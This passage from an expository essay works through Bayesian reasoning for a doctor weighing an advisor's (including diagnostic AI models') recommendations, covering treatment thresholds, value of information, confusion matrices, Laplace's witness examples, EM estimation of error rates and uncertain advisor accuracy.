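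With two hypotheses, this is the standard likelihood-ratio test. *Social Teaching* (Rhim and Goyal, 2012) uses it for a decision maker whose two kinds of error are not equally bad. If missing D is twice as bad as missing A, the ratio needed to choose D falls from 12 to 6. A recommendation of D from the 80% advisor then no longer produces a tie, and she should act on it.

Often she does not have to choose one disease over the others at all. She can treat D as a precaution while she still thinks A just as likely, and the question is then whether D is probable enough to justify the treatment. Pauker and Kassirer answered this in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Treatment brings some net benefit to a patient who has the disease and some net harm to one who doesn't. If the disease has probability p, treatment is worthwhile when p × benefit is greater than (1 − p) ×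 harm, which means when p is above

treatment threshold = harm / (benefit + harm) = 1 / (1 + benefit/harm)

Suppose treating D does 7 units of good to a patient who has it and 3 units of harm to one who does not. The doctor should then treat when the probability of D is above 3/(3 + 7), or 0.30. Without advice the probability is 0.05, which is too low. A recommendation of D from the 80% advisor raises it to 0.39, which justifies treatment even though A is equally likely. Among 1,000 patients, the advisor names D for about 103, of whom 40 have it. Treating all 103 does 280 units of good and 190 of harm.

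With a slightly less accurate advisor, the most probable disease can differ from the one the doctor should treat. If an advisor with an accuracy of 0.75 recommends D, the probability of A is 0.43 and the probability of D is 0.32. The doctor should record A as the most likely diagnosis but treat D. If the advisor's accuracy is 0.70, the same recommendation raises the probability of D to only 0.27, and she should not treat D.

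Pauker and Kassirer also derived two thresholds for deciding whether to test. Below the lower one, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the upper one, she should treat without testing. The 80% advisor can serve as a risk-free test for D if the doctor attends only to whether it names D. If D's prior is below about 3.4%, its probability stays under 0.30 even when the advisor recommends D. If the prior is above about 67%, the probability stays over 0.30 even when the advisor names something else. Between these priors, the recommendation can change whether she treats. A test that carries risks is worth doing over a narrower range.

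The threshold formula assumes that a disease's severity doesn't depend on its probability. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, point out that this fails when doctors define a disease by the event that the treatment should prevent. For a patient who has had a blood clot and may have another, using the risk of a second clot as both the probability of disease and a measure of its harm counts that risk twice. They suggest treating the diagnosis as certain and setting a threshold for the risk of the event instead. If harm from the treatment and a second clot count equally, that threshold is the treatment's risk of harm divided by the proportion of clots it prevents. A drug that harms 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots would be worth giving when the risk of another clot is above 2.5%. The threshold should change if a patient weighs the two outcomes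 differently.

### What the advice is worth

The value of the advice is how much better the doctor can expect to do by hearing it before she decides. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) and *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) both define this value for someone who uses the information perfectly, so it is an upper limit on what a real user gains. If all mistakes are equally bad, the value is the increase in her chance of being right. For the 80% advisor this is 0.80 − 0.60, or 20 percentage points. Recommendations of B contribute 16 of these points and recommendations of C the other 4. A recommendation of A adds nothing because she would choose A anyway, and a recommendation of D adds nothing because it leaves A and D equally likely, at 39% each.

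A recommendation's value depends on the decision as well as the information. An advisor with an accuracy of 0.40 gives the doctor about 0.06 bits on average, but it has no value when she must choose one of four diagnoses, because it never changes her choice. If she instead had to report a numerical estimate, with larger penalties for larger errors, she could adjust the estimate slightly after each recommendation. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) prove for a model of this kind that any non-redundant AI signal improves the estimate, provided the user knows how the signal relates to the truth.

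Two pieces of advice can together improve a decision that neither would change alone. If two independent advisors with an accuracy of 0.40 both name B, their combined factor is 4, which is enough for the doctor to switch from A. Consulting both raises the doctor's chance of being right from 60% to 61.6%. The effect is larger in an example from Amin and colleagues, where one patient in a thousand has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who do not. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%.

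### Why free advice cannot have negative value

Free advice never has a negative value for a doctor who updates by Bayes' rule. I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. According to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Good was answering A. J. Ayer's question about why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Torsell also notes that several people had reached similar results earlier, including the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931, L. J. Savage in 1954 and Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note.

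The table for the 70% advisor shows why. A doctor who decides without advice has to use the same diagnosis in all four columns, so the best she can do is the largest row total, 0.60 for A. A doctor who hears the advice can pick the best diagnosis in each column separately. The sum of the column maxima cannot be smaller than any row total, because she could still choose the same diagnosis in every column. The advice has positive value unless one diagnosis is best, or tied for best, in every column.

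The guarantee holds only on average. With the 70% advisor, recommendations of B and C correct the doctor's diagnosis for 245 patients in 1,000 but change a right diagnosis to a wrong one for 120. The guarantee also assumes that consulting the advisor has no drawbacks. If consulting had a drawback as bad as losing 15 percentage points of accuracy, it would still be worthwhile with the 80% advisor but not with the 70% advisor, whose advice raises accuracy by only 12.5 points.

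### How a doctor can lose by listening

The proof also assumes that the doctor correctly identifies the best choice in each column. Suppose she instead treats the advisor's accuracy as the probability that its recommendation is right. If that accuracy is 0.50, she follows every recommendation and is right 50% of the time. She would have been right 60% of the time without advice, and 62.5% of the time if she had used the advice properly. Amin and colleagues express a person's actual gain as the value of the information minus a penalty for misusing it. The penalty can equal or exceed the value, which may be why radiologists in one large experiment gained nothing on average from AI predictions. Morris and Shin, in *The rationality and efficacy of decisions under uncertainty*, likewise find that information can have negative value for someone who misjudges how the signals relate to the truth.

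Reacting too little is safer than reacting too much. Suppose the doctor moves only halfway from her prior to the correct posterior. When the 80% advisor names B, she gives B a probability of 0.525 and A 0.38, and switches to B as she should. When the advisor names C, she gives C 0.34 and A 0.44, and stays with A when she should switch to C. She is right 76% of the time, compared with 80% if she updated fully and 60% if she decided alone. Underreacting can only make her fail to switch when she should. Since A is the most probable diagnosis in her prior, another diagnosis can overtake it at the halfway point only if it also does so in the correct posterior.

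Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, explains that this holds for decisions in general and credits the result to Morris and Shin and to Braghieri. Someone who underreacts in this way never does worse on average with information than without it. But for anyone who overreacts, there is some decision in which the information does harm, and the expected loss can be arbitrarily large.

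Someone who underreacts to evidence can do worse with better information. In Whitmeyer's example, a hypothesis has a prior probability of 1/2, and an action gains 20 if the hypothesis is true and loses 30 if it is false, so acting is worthwhile above a probability of 3/5. A simple test gives a correct posterior of either 0 or 3/4. Someone who moves only halfway from the prior to the correct posterior treats 3/4 as 5/8, acts, and earns 5 on average. A more detailed test splits the high result into two equally common grades, with correct posteriors of 5/8 and 7/8. Both justify acting, but the same person treats 5/8 as 9/16, doesn't act on that grade, and earns only about 4.6 on average. Whitmeyer proves that, among rules that distort the correct posterior in the same way whatever the source of the evidence, only Bayes' rule ensures that more information is sometimes better and never worse.

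## What if the advisor confuses some diagnoses more than others?

So far we have assumed that a mistaken advisor names each false diagnosis equally often. In practice, an advisor that misses a disease usually names one that resembles it. If B looks like A, many of the patients for whom the advisor recommends B will have A, which the doctor already thought most likely.

To allow for this, she needs the advisor's confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that the advisor names each diagnosis, given each true diagnosis. In the matrix below, the advisor still recognises each diagnosis 80% of the time, but whenever it misses A, it names B.

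| True diagnosis | Names A | Names B | Names C | Names D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | **0.20** | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.067 | 0.80 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| C | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.80 | 0.067 |
| D | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.80 |

When the advisor names B, the doctor applies Bayes' rule to the column for B. For any diagnosis j and any recommendation i, the posterior is

P(j | names i) = p_j × P(names i | j) / [sum over every diagnosis k of p_k × P(names i | k)]

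B contributes 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, as before. A now contributes 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 instead of 0.04, and C and D together add 0.01. The posterior for B is 0.20/0.33, or 0.61. If the advisor never names B when the patient has A, A contributes nothing and the posterior for B is 0.20/0.21, or 0.95. The next table gives the posterior of whichever diagnosis the advisor names.

| When the advisor misses A, it names | A, if named | B, if named | C, if named | D, if named |
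|---|---|---|---|---|
| always B | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| B, C or D equally often | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| C or D equally often, never B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The advisor's accuracy is 0.80 in all three rows. If all its mistakes about A go to B, it never recommends D for a patient who has A, so a recommendation of D is much stronger evidence for D than when some of those mistakes go to D. In the bottom row, A is still the most likely diagnosis, at 0.49, after the advisor recommends D, so the doctor should overrule it. She is then right 82% of the time overall, compared with 80% for the advisor. When the advisor's errors are evenly spread, she can do no better than follow its recommendations.

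The likelihood ratio also now depends on which diagnoses are being compared. If the advisor always recommends B when it misses A, a recommendation of B favours B over A by 4 to 1 and B over C by 12 to 1. The recommendation therefore makes A more probable relative to C, from six times as probable to 18 times.

*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) uses this formula with the roles reversed. An image classifier supplies the probabilities, and a person supplies a single label. On one set of photographs, the classifier was wrong 6.1% of the time and the people 4.6%, but the combination was wrong only 2.9% of the time.

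### Laplace's warnings

Laplace knew that his result for number 79 depended on how a lying witness chooses which number to announce. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, he changes the example so that the witness has bet on 79 and gains from announcing it. Suppose that when the witness lies, he picks 79 one time in nine instead of one time in 999. The probability that another number came out and he falsely announced 79 is then 999/1000 × 1/10 × 1/9, or 111/10,000. The probability that 79 came out and he truthfully announced it is still 9/10,000. The posterior falls from 9/10 to 9/120, or 7.5%, although he is as truthful as before. The bet might also make him more truthful when 79 does come out, but Laplace shows that even if the witness then always told the truth, the posterior would be only 10/121, or about 8.3%.

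A diagnostic program can behave in much the same way without any motive. Suppose its developers wanted it never to miss D, so its only mistakes are recommending D when the patient has A, B or C. If it recognises A, B and C 80% of the time and always recognises D, its recommendation of D would raise the probability of D from 0.05 to only 0.21.

Another of his examples uses an urn with one white ball and 999 black ones. A witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces that the white ball was drawn. The prior is 1/1000, as it was for number 79, but the posterior is now 9/1008, less than 1%. A witness lying about the number has 999 false numbers to choose from and rarely picks 79, but a witness lying about a black ball can only say "white". The announcement of "white" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9, compared with 8,991 for the announcement of 79.

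Laplace concluded that testimony to extraordinary events deserves less belief. But the drawing of number 79 was as improbable as the drawing of the white ball, so his two examples suggest that belief should also depend on how likely a mistaken witness would be to give that particular report. Palonen (2016), in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, credits the philosopher John Earman with the general point. If a witness reports that John Doe won the lottery, and witnesses are wrong 10% of the time, we still need to know how likely a mistaken witness would be to name John Doe.

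Honest mistakes can be uneven too. Laplace notes in his treatise that a witness will more easily confuse tickets that resemble each other, and adds that it would be very difficult to put all such considerations into a formula. A confusion matrix provides that formula, but someone still has to fill in its entries. Resemblance alone need not change his answer of 9/10. If the witness reads 78 as 79 as often as he reads 79 as 78, and likewise for every other pair, he announces 79 by mistake as often as he would if his mistakes were spread evenly, but the mistakes come from fewer numbers. The doctor can't assume that her answer will stay the same, because her priors are unequal and it matters a great deal whether the mistakes come from A or from D.

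### Yes-or-no questions

When the only possibilities are disease and no disease, the confusion matrix needs just two numbers, the test's sensitivity and its specificity (the proportion of people without the disease who test negative). *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the likelihood ratios by which a result multiplies the odds of disease, which are sensitivity/(1 − specificity) for a positive result and (1 − sensitivity)/specificity for a negative one. Using a single accuracy figure amounts to assuming that sensitivity and specificity are equal.

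In 1835, speakers in the French parliament used a formula of Laplace's to argue that convictions by seven jurors against five must include a great many mistakes. The formula assumed that a juror was as likely to be right about a guilty defendant as about an innocent one. The French statistician Bienaymé objected to that assumption in 1838, in *Probabilité des jugements et des témoignages*. He replied that a juror takes special care before writing the fatal "yes" on a ballot, but has no such reason for care before writing "no".

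Suppose a juror votes to convict 70% of guilty defendants and 5% of innocent ones. If half of all defendants are guilty, the juror is right 82.5% of the time. If we used 82.5% as the juror's accuracy for both guilty and innocent defendants, we would treat either vote as favouring its conclusion by 4.7 to 1. That would understate the evidence from a vote to convict, which favours guilt by 14 to 1, and overstate the evidence from a vote to acquit, which favours innocence by only about 3 to 1.

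In Palonen's model, when one witness reports an uncommon event and a very large number of others have reported only the common one, the probability of the uncommon event approaches 0.5. This is because so much agreement is itself evidence that witnesses rarely make mistakes. But the result depends on witnesses being equally reliable about both kinds of event, an assumption that Palonen acknowledges and Bienaymé would have disputed.

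Bienaymé also had the practical complaint that if the chance of a mistake can vary with the facts of the case, there are too many unknowns to determine from the court statistics. Replacing the doctor's single figure with a full matrix raises the same difficulty.

### Evenness depends on how one groups the diagnoses

Errors can be even on one list of diagnoses and uneven on another. Suppose the original advisor really does spread its mistakes evenly over A, B, C and D, but the doctor's software combines C and D into "other". The matrix becomes

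| True diagnosis | Names A | Names B | Names other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.067 | 0.133 |
| B | 0.067 | 0.80 | 0.133 |
| Other | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.867 |

When the advisor misdiagnoses a patient with A, it is now twice as likely to say "other" as to say B, because "other" covers both C and D. The advisor also seems better at recognising "other" than A or B, because naming C for a patient with D no longer counts as a mistake.

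If the doctor ignored this and used the simple formula with three diagnoses and an accuracy of 0.80, she would give B a posterior of 0.73 when the advisor names it. The right answer is still 0.80, because nothing about B has changed. For "other" she would get 0.59 instead of 0.53.

Grouping can also hide errors. *Measurement in Health and Disease* describes how combining categories affects kappa, a measure of how far two raters agree beyond chance. Combining categories tends to lower kappa if wrong answers fall into each category regardless of the truth, but combining neighbouring categories tends to raise it if wrong answers mostly fall next to the truth. Similarly, a developer can make a program look more accurate by merging the diseases it confuses.

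### Where the mistakes of diagnostic AI fall

Recent studies of diagnostic AI mostly find that errors cluster. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI models on a problem close to the doctor's. Each model received the histories and photographs of 200 patients with blistering diseases of the mouth, 50 for each of four diseases, and had to choose one of the four. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 92% of the time and Gemini Pro 3 86%. In 12 of Claude's 16 errors and 16 of Gemini's 28, the model mistook linear IgA bullous dermatosis for mucous membrane pemphigoid.

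All four diseases were equally common, so each diagnosis Claude gave would have been right 92% of the time if it had the same accuracy for every disease and its errors were evenly spread, but its mistakes did not follow that pattern.

| Disease Claude named | Times named | Times right | Proportion right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pemphigus vulgaris | 46 | 46 | 100% |
| Bullous pemphigoid | 50 | 50 | 100% |
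| Linear IgA bullous dermatosis | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Mucous membrane pemphigoid | 64 | 50 | 78% |

A doctor who hears "mucous membrane pemphigoid" should trust the answer less than the accuracy suggests, and should know which other disease to check for. Counting the two confusable diseases as one would raise Claude's accuracy to 98%. The models didn't have the biopsy and antibody findings that separate these diseases, so some of the confusion may come from the evidence rather than the models.

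The same pattern appears in *A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata*, which tested a program that classifies bone X-rays as normal, benign or malignant. The program missed 38 of 342 malignant tumours. It called 37 of the 38 benign and one normal, where an even split would have put 19 in each group. In *Confidence-guided integration of otoscopy videos and tympanometry for middle ear disease diagnosis*, the most common error was instead to call a diseased ear normal. That program misclassified 17 abnormal ears, calling nine of them normal. With about a hundred ears in six categories, these counts are only a rough guide.

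Two advisors can have similar accuracy and make opposite mistakes. *Structural error asymmetry and harm-weighted analysis of ChatGPT versus ICU Physicians* (Gulen, Gözden and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) on 50 intensive-care patients whose blood might be too acidic or too alkaline. The doctors were right in 82% of cases and ChatGPT in 72%, but the sample was small enough that the difference could be due to chance. Of the 24 patients with a mixed disorder, in which several disturbances occur together, the doctors recognised 23 and ChatGPT 15. ChatGPT called four of the nine it missed normal, a mistake the doctors never made.

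But the doctors also reported mixed disorders in seven patients who had none, and ChatGPT did so in three. ChatGPT was therefore right in 15 of the 18 cases where it reported a mixed disorder, and the doctors were right in 23 of 30. Of the 32 patients in whom ChatGPT reported no mixed disorder, 9 had one, compared with 1 of 20 for the doctors. A report of a mixed disorder was, if anything, stronger evidence when it came from ChatGPT, but the lack of such a report was much weaker evidence that the patient had none.

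More specialised models may have more uneven errors. *CardioVascBench* (2026) compared models on Chinese heart patients' records and found that a general model's mistakes were scattered, while a medical model's were more concentrated among related conditions. This comparison of individual models doesn't show that medical training caused the difference, but that would make sense, since such training should help a model at least identify the right family of diseases.

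### Estimating the matrix from past cases

If the doctor has past cases with a known diagnosis, she can fill in the matrix by counting. Of the patients who turned out to have A, she finds the share for whom the advisor named B, and she does the same for every other entry. But she will have few cases of the rare diagnoses. Among 200 past patients with her usual mix of diseases, about 120 have A, and an advisor with accuracy 0.80 makes about 24 mistakes on them. Only ten have D, so the advisor makes about two mistakes on them, which is too few to estimate how often it gives each of the three wrong diagnoses.

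To handle small samples, Kerrigan and colleagues start with a matrix in which every kind of error is equally likely, then update it with the data. Suppose the doctor starts with ten imaginary patients with A, with the advisor's errors spread evenly over the other diagnoses. She then observes 20 real patients with A, and the advisor names A for 16 and B for four. From the real patients alone, the probability that the advisor names B for a patient with A is 4/20, or 0.20. Including the imaginary patients makes it 4.67/30, or 0.16, and the probability of B after a recommendation of B is then 0.66. As she collects more cases, the imaginary ones matter less. With this kind of starting matrix, Kerrigan and colleagues needed as few as ten labelled images to combine people and classifiers effectively. A version with a single accuracy figure for the person also needed very little data, but it fitted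 less well.

Often nobody knows the true diagnosis even afterwards. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's errors anyway, provided several observers have assessed the same patients. Their data came from five anaesthetists who rated patients' fitness for surgery. The method alternates between two calculations:

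1. Start with a rough probability of each diagnosis for each patient, for instance from the observers' majority opinion.
2. Estimate every observer's confusion matrix by counting, as if these probabilities were the truth. A patient who is 70% likely to have A counts as 0.7 of a patient with A.
3. Use those matrices and Bayes' rule to recalculate each patient's probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

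The method rates an observer as reliable if they often agree with reliable colleagues, and gives their opinion more weight in the next round. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, explain that each round makes the observed answers more probable under the model, but the procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best one. They reduce this risk by calculating a better starting point from the patterns of agreement between groups of observers. They also describe a "one-coin" version, which assumes that each observer has a single accuracy and evenly spread errors, as the doctor first assumed about her advisor.

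For a yes-or-no question, the method needs at least three observers. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, count five unknowns with two observers: two error rates for each observer and the frequency of the disease. The observers' answers supply only three independent figures, too few to estimate all five. With three observers, there are seven unknowns and seven independent figures.

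They apply the method to three doctors who read the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lung's lining. They estimate that the readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of the affected men, and wrongly flagged between 1% and 3.5% of the others. The first reader was right about nearly 98% of the men but missed almost a quarter of those affected. If the majority opinion were taken as the truth, the estimated shares of missed cases would be only 15%, 25% and 16%, because an affected man missed by two readers would count as healthy.

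These estimates assume that, for any given true state of the lungs, readers make their mistakes independently. The second reader looks the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig point out that the other two may have made the same mistakes. The method is still used for AI systems that grade other systems' work, but *AGORA* (2026) points out that the method's fixed categories don't fit if the quality being graded is a matter of degree.

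### The same advisor with different patients

A published accuracy may not hold in another clinic, for two reasons. One is that many diseases are a matter of degree. The simpler one is that overall accuracy is an average over patients, so it depends on how common each disease is. Claude recognised all the patients with bullous pemphigoid but only 76% of those with linear IgA bullous dermatosis. Abou-Bakr and colleagues used the same confusion matrix to recalculate its accuracy for an illustrative clinic where 45% of patients have bullous pemphigoid and 5% have linear IgA bullous dermatosis. Its accuracy rose from 92.0% to 96.8% because there were fewer hard cases.

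The matrix can also change from one group of patients to another. Usher-Smith and colleagues explain that a test is most likely to misclassify people who are close to the dividing line between healthy and ill, and some clinics see more of these people than others. They imagine a family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection. In a study that compared hospital patients who had clear infections with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test's sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. In the general population, they were 72% and 92%. If 10% of the doctor's own patients are infected, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the hospital figures and 50% by the general-population figures.

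That example is invented, but they also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses. In about a third of them, sensitivity or specificity varied with how common the disease was. Treating a test's sensitivity as fixed is therefore an approximation, so a doctor should prefer figures from patients like her own.

### When evenly spread errors are a reasonable default

The simple model makes most sense when mistakes have little to do with the disease, as when a clerk mixes up patients' files or copies the wrong code. It is also a sensible starting point when the doctor knows how accurate the advisor is but not which errors it tends to make. If she knows that two diseases look alike, she has reason to expect the advisor to confuse them more often. Doctors may not adjust for this unprompted, and in one experiment Danish doctors treated an uneven AI signal as if it were even.

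She rarely needs the whole matrix. When the advisor names B, the most important entry is how often it names B for patients who have A, because A has by far the largest prior of B's rivals. Depending on that entry alone, the probability of B can be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.95. If all the advisor's errors on C and D went to B as well, the probability would only drop from 0.61 to 0.57. The entry for A is also among the easiest to estimate, because A is common enough to provide many past cases.

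She can also check whether the answer would affect her decision. If the advisor recommends B, B remains more probable than A however the advisor's errors on A are divided among the other diagnoses. She can therefore switch to B without the answer if she only has to choose a diagnosis. If the advisor recommends D, the probability of D could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.63, depending on how often the advisor mistakes A for D. That range includes the 0.30 threshold for treating D, so before treating D she should ask how often the advisor names D for patients who turn out to have A.

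## What if the advisor's accuracy is uncertain?

The doctor will rarely know an advisor's accuracy as exactly as we have assumed. The figure may come from a few dozen past cases, or from patients unlike hers. Suppose the advisor is a program with two versions, one with an accuracy of 0.95 and the other 0.65. Its errors are again evenly spread. The doctor doesn't know which version her hospital has, so she gives each a probability of 0.50.

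This uncertainty doesn't change any of her posteriors after a single recommendation. If the patient has B, the program names B with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.80. If the patient has A, it names B with probability 0.5 × 0.05/3 + 0.5 × 0.35/3 = 0.067. These are the same probabilities she used when she knew the accuracy was 0.80.

She has to average the accuracies, not the likelihood ratios. L is 57 for the better version and 5.6 for the weaker one, which average to about 31. If the advisor names D, using 31 would raise the probability of D from 0.05 to 0.62 instead of to 0.39.

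The same averaging works for a doctor who only partly believes the advertised accuracy. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) models a person who is told how a source behaves and applies Bayes' rule to a weighted average of that description and some alternative. Suppose the doctor gives a 70% chance that the advertised accuracy of 0.80 is correct and a 30% chance that the program guesses at random, with an accuracy of 0.25. The weighted average is 0.635, so a recommendation of D should raise the probability of D only to 0.22.

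### Several recommendations from the same advisor

The average accuracy is no longer enough when the same advisor gives more than one recommendation. Suppose the program analyses two separate samples from one patient and names D both times, and that for a given version of the program, its mistakes on the two samples are independent. If the accuracy were known to be 0.80, the combined likelihood ratio would be 12 × 12 = 144, which would raise the probability of D to 0.88.

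Because the program could be either of two versions, the doctor has to calculate the probability of both recommendations together under each version, then average the results. If the patient has D, the program names D twice with probability (0.95² + 0.65²)/2, or 0.66. If the patient has A, it does so with probability [(0.05/3)² + (0.35/3)²]/2, or 0.0069. The ratio is about 95, which raises the probability of D to 0.83. The second recommendation is weaker evidence than the first because the doctor may have the less accurate version, which would make both recommendations weak.

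### What a recommendation reveals about the advisor

A recommendation is also evidence about which version of the advisor she has. She can work out how strong that evidence is by comparing how often each version would name that diagnosis for a patient like this one.

| Advisor names | Probability, better version | Probability, weaker version | Chance that this is the better version | Expected accuracy on the next patient |
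|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.577 | 0.437 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.110 | 0.170 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| D | 0.063 | 0.143 | 0.31 | 0.74 |

Her trust in the advisor is the probability she gives to its being the better version. It falls from 0.50 to 0.31 after a recommendation of D because that recommendation is probably wrong. If a biopsy later confirmed D, her trust should be 0.95/(0.95 + 0.65), or 0.59. If the biopsy ruled D out, it should be 0.05/(0.05 + 0.35), or 0.125. Before the biopsy she gives D a 39% chance, so her trust is the average of 0.59 and 0.125 weighted by 39% and 61%, which is 0.31.

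The general rule comes from writing the probability of the recommendation as a function of accuracy. For a diagnosis with prior p, an advisor of accuracy a names it with probability

ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)/(K − 1) = (1 − p)/(K − 1) + a(Kp − 1)/(K − 1)

Only the last term contains a. If p is above 1/K, that term is positive, so a more accurate advisor would name this diagnosis more often, and hearing it should raise the doctor's trust. If p is below 1/K, hearing it should lower her trust. If p is exactly 1/K, as for B, good and bad advisors name the diagnosis equally often, so she learns nothing about her advisor's accuracy.

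So it can be rational to trust an advisor less for saying something surprising, while still giving its claim more credence than before. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) gives the example of someone who tells you that the Earth is flat. You should then find the claim very slightly more probable and the speaker less reliable. Similarly, the doctor raises her probability of D from 0.05 to 0.39 and lowers her trust in the advisor from 0.50 to 0.31.

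She shouldn't then discount D again, because the 0.39 already reflects the chance that she has the weaker version. If she lowered the expected accuracy to 0.74 and recalculated D with it, she would get 0.31, but she would have counted her surprise twice. She should use the lower accuracy for the next patient. If that patient has the same priors and the program names B, the probability of B should rise to 0.74 instead of 0.80.

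### Two models from philosophy

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simpler model of an uncertain source in 2003. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare it with a later one by Erik Olsson. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, whose reports have nothing to do with the truth. If r is the probability that the source is reliable, p the prior of what it reports, and q the probability that a randomiser would make that report, the source is reliable after the report with probability

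pr / [pr + (1 − r)q]

If the advisor is either always right or picks at random, the doctor's trust is the probability that it is always right. A recommendation raises that trust if the recommended diagnosis was already more probable than the randomiser's chance of naming it. A randomiser that picks evenly among four diagnoses names each with probability 1/4, so the threshold is again 1/K, where K is the number of diagnoses. For the overall accuracy to be 0.80, the doctor's initial trust has to be 0.73. A recommendation of D would then lower trust to 0.35, and a recommendation of A would raise it to 0.87. The probability of D would still rise to 0.39 if D were recommended, because the effect of a single recommendation on the diagnoses depends only on the advisor's average accuracy.

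This model gives a very different answer when the advisor contradicts itself. If the program names D from one sample and A from another, it must be guessing, because a perfect advisor could not do this, and the doctor should return to her priors. If she instead has one of the two versions with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.65, the contradiction makes it likely that she has the weaker one, but its recommendations still carry some information, and she should give A a probability of 0.85.

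Olsson's 2011 model allows an advisor any degree of reliability, from always right to always wrong. Researchers usually apply it one report at a time, updating the belief and the trust and then treating them as independent when the next report arrives. Merdes and colleagues point out that this isn't quite Bayesian, because each report links the belief to the trust. After a recommendation of D, the doctor probably has the better version of the advisor if the patient has D, and almost certainly the weaker version if not. If she ignored this link, she would give A a probability of 0.84 after hearing D and then A, but 0.87 after hearing A and then D. The correct probability is 0.85 in either order. To get it, she has to remember every recommendation and recalculate from the beginning, which few people could do.

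A more serious objection is that revising trust in this way may not help much. Merdes and colleagues simulated agents who received ten reports on a yes-or-no question from one source, whose true reliability ranged from 0 to 1. Agents who began undecided about the question and mildly trusting of the source were about as accurate after the reports as agents who never revised their trust. They believed a source that always lied, because its reports agreed with one another and they had nothing else to check them against. Agents who knew in advance how often the answer was yes judged the source better, at least when yes was very common or very rare, but their answers improved much less.

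### How people come to trust different advisors

Since the rule depends on the prior, two people can hear the same advice and draw opposite conclusions about who is reliable. Suppose a second doctor swaps the first doctor's priors for A and D, giving D 0.60 and A 0.05. Both consult two independent advisors, each equally likely to have an accuracy of 0.95 or 0.65. The first advisor names A and the second names D. The first doctor's probability that an advisor has the higher accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.54 for the one who named A and falls to 0.16 for the one who named D. The second doctor gets the same figures with the advisors swapped. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but they will listen to different advisors on the next patient.

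People's beliefs can also diverge without this feedback from belief to trust. Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that different initial views about the sources' reliability are enough. If one doctor thinks the advisor's accuracy is 0.80 and another thinks it is 0.10, a recommendation of B makes the first doctor more confident in B and the second less confident.

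An advisor who wants to be trusted has a reason to exploit all this. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), consumers who are unsure of a news outlet's quality think better of it when its reports match what they already expected. Outlets therefore slant their reports towards their customers' beliefs, even though this can leave everyone worse off, including the outlets. A consultant who privately thinks the patient has D, and who wants the doctor to call again, faces the same temptation to say A. The slant is smaller in their model when consumers get independent evidence of the truth, because a confirmed D would do more for the consultant's reputation than an unconfirmed A. (In the two-version example, it would give a trust of 0.59 against 0.57.)

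These conclusions depend on the accuracy of the doctor's priors. Suppose she has moved to a clinic where the four diagnoses are equally common, but she still uses her old priors for every patient. Her program is the better version, with an accuracy of 0.95. Over 20 patients it names each diagnosis five times, as she should expect of any advisor with evenly spread errors in this clinic. But given her priors, she would expect it to name C and D far less often. If she never finds out the true diagnoses, her trust that it is the better version will fall from 0.50 to less than 0.01, and she will hold to her mistaken priors more firmly whenever it disagrees with them.

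*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) shows that even a small error of this kind can have large effects. People in its model judge news sources by comparing the reports with their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be unbiased. A source's accuracy is its correlation with the truth, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. If someone's reasoning has a correlation of only 0.10 with the truth, even a perfect source will have a correlation of only 0.10 with her reasoning. If a slight political bias also gives her reasoning a correlation of 0.05 with her party's line, a source that only repeats that line will seem half as accurate as the perfect one, although it contains no information.

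In the model, the weaker a person's own reasoning is, the more a given bias distorts her judgement of the sources. She may also become overconfident in her own reasoning. Seeing a wide range of sources doesn't necessarily help, since she judges all of them by the same faulty standard.

### Learning from feedback

The way out is to find out what the patients actually had. The usual way to learn an accuracy from known outcomes is the beta-binomial model, which starts from imaginary past cases, as the doctor did when she estimated her confusion matrix. If she starts with α imaginary correct recommendations and β imaginary mistakes, her expected accuracy is α/(α + β). After s correct recommendations and f mistakes in real cases,

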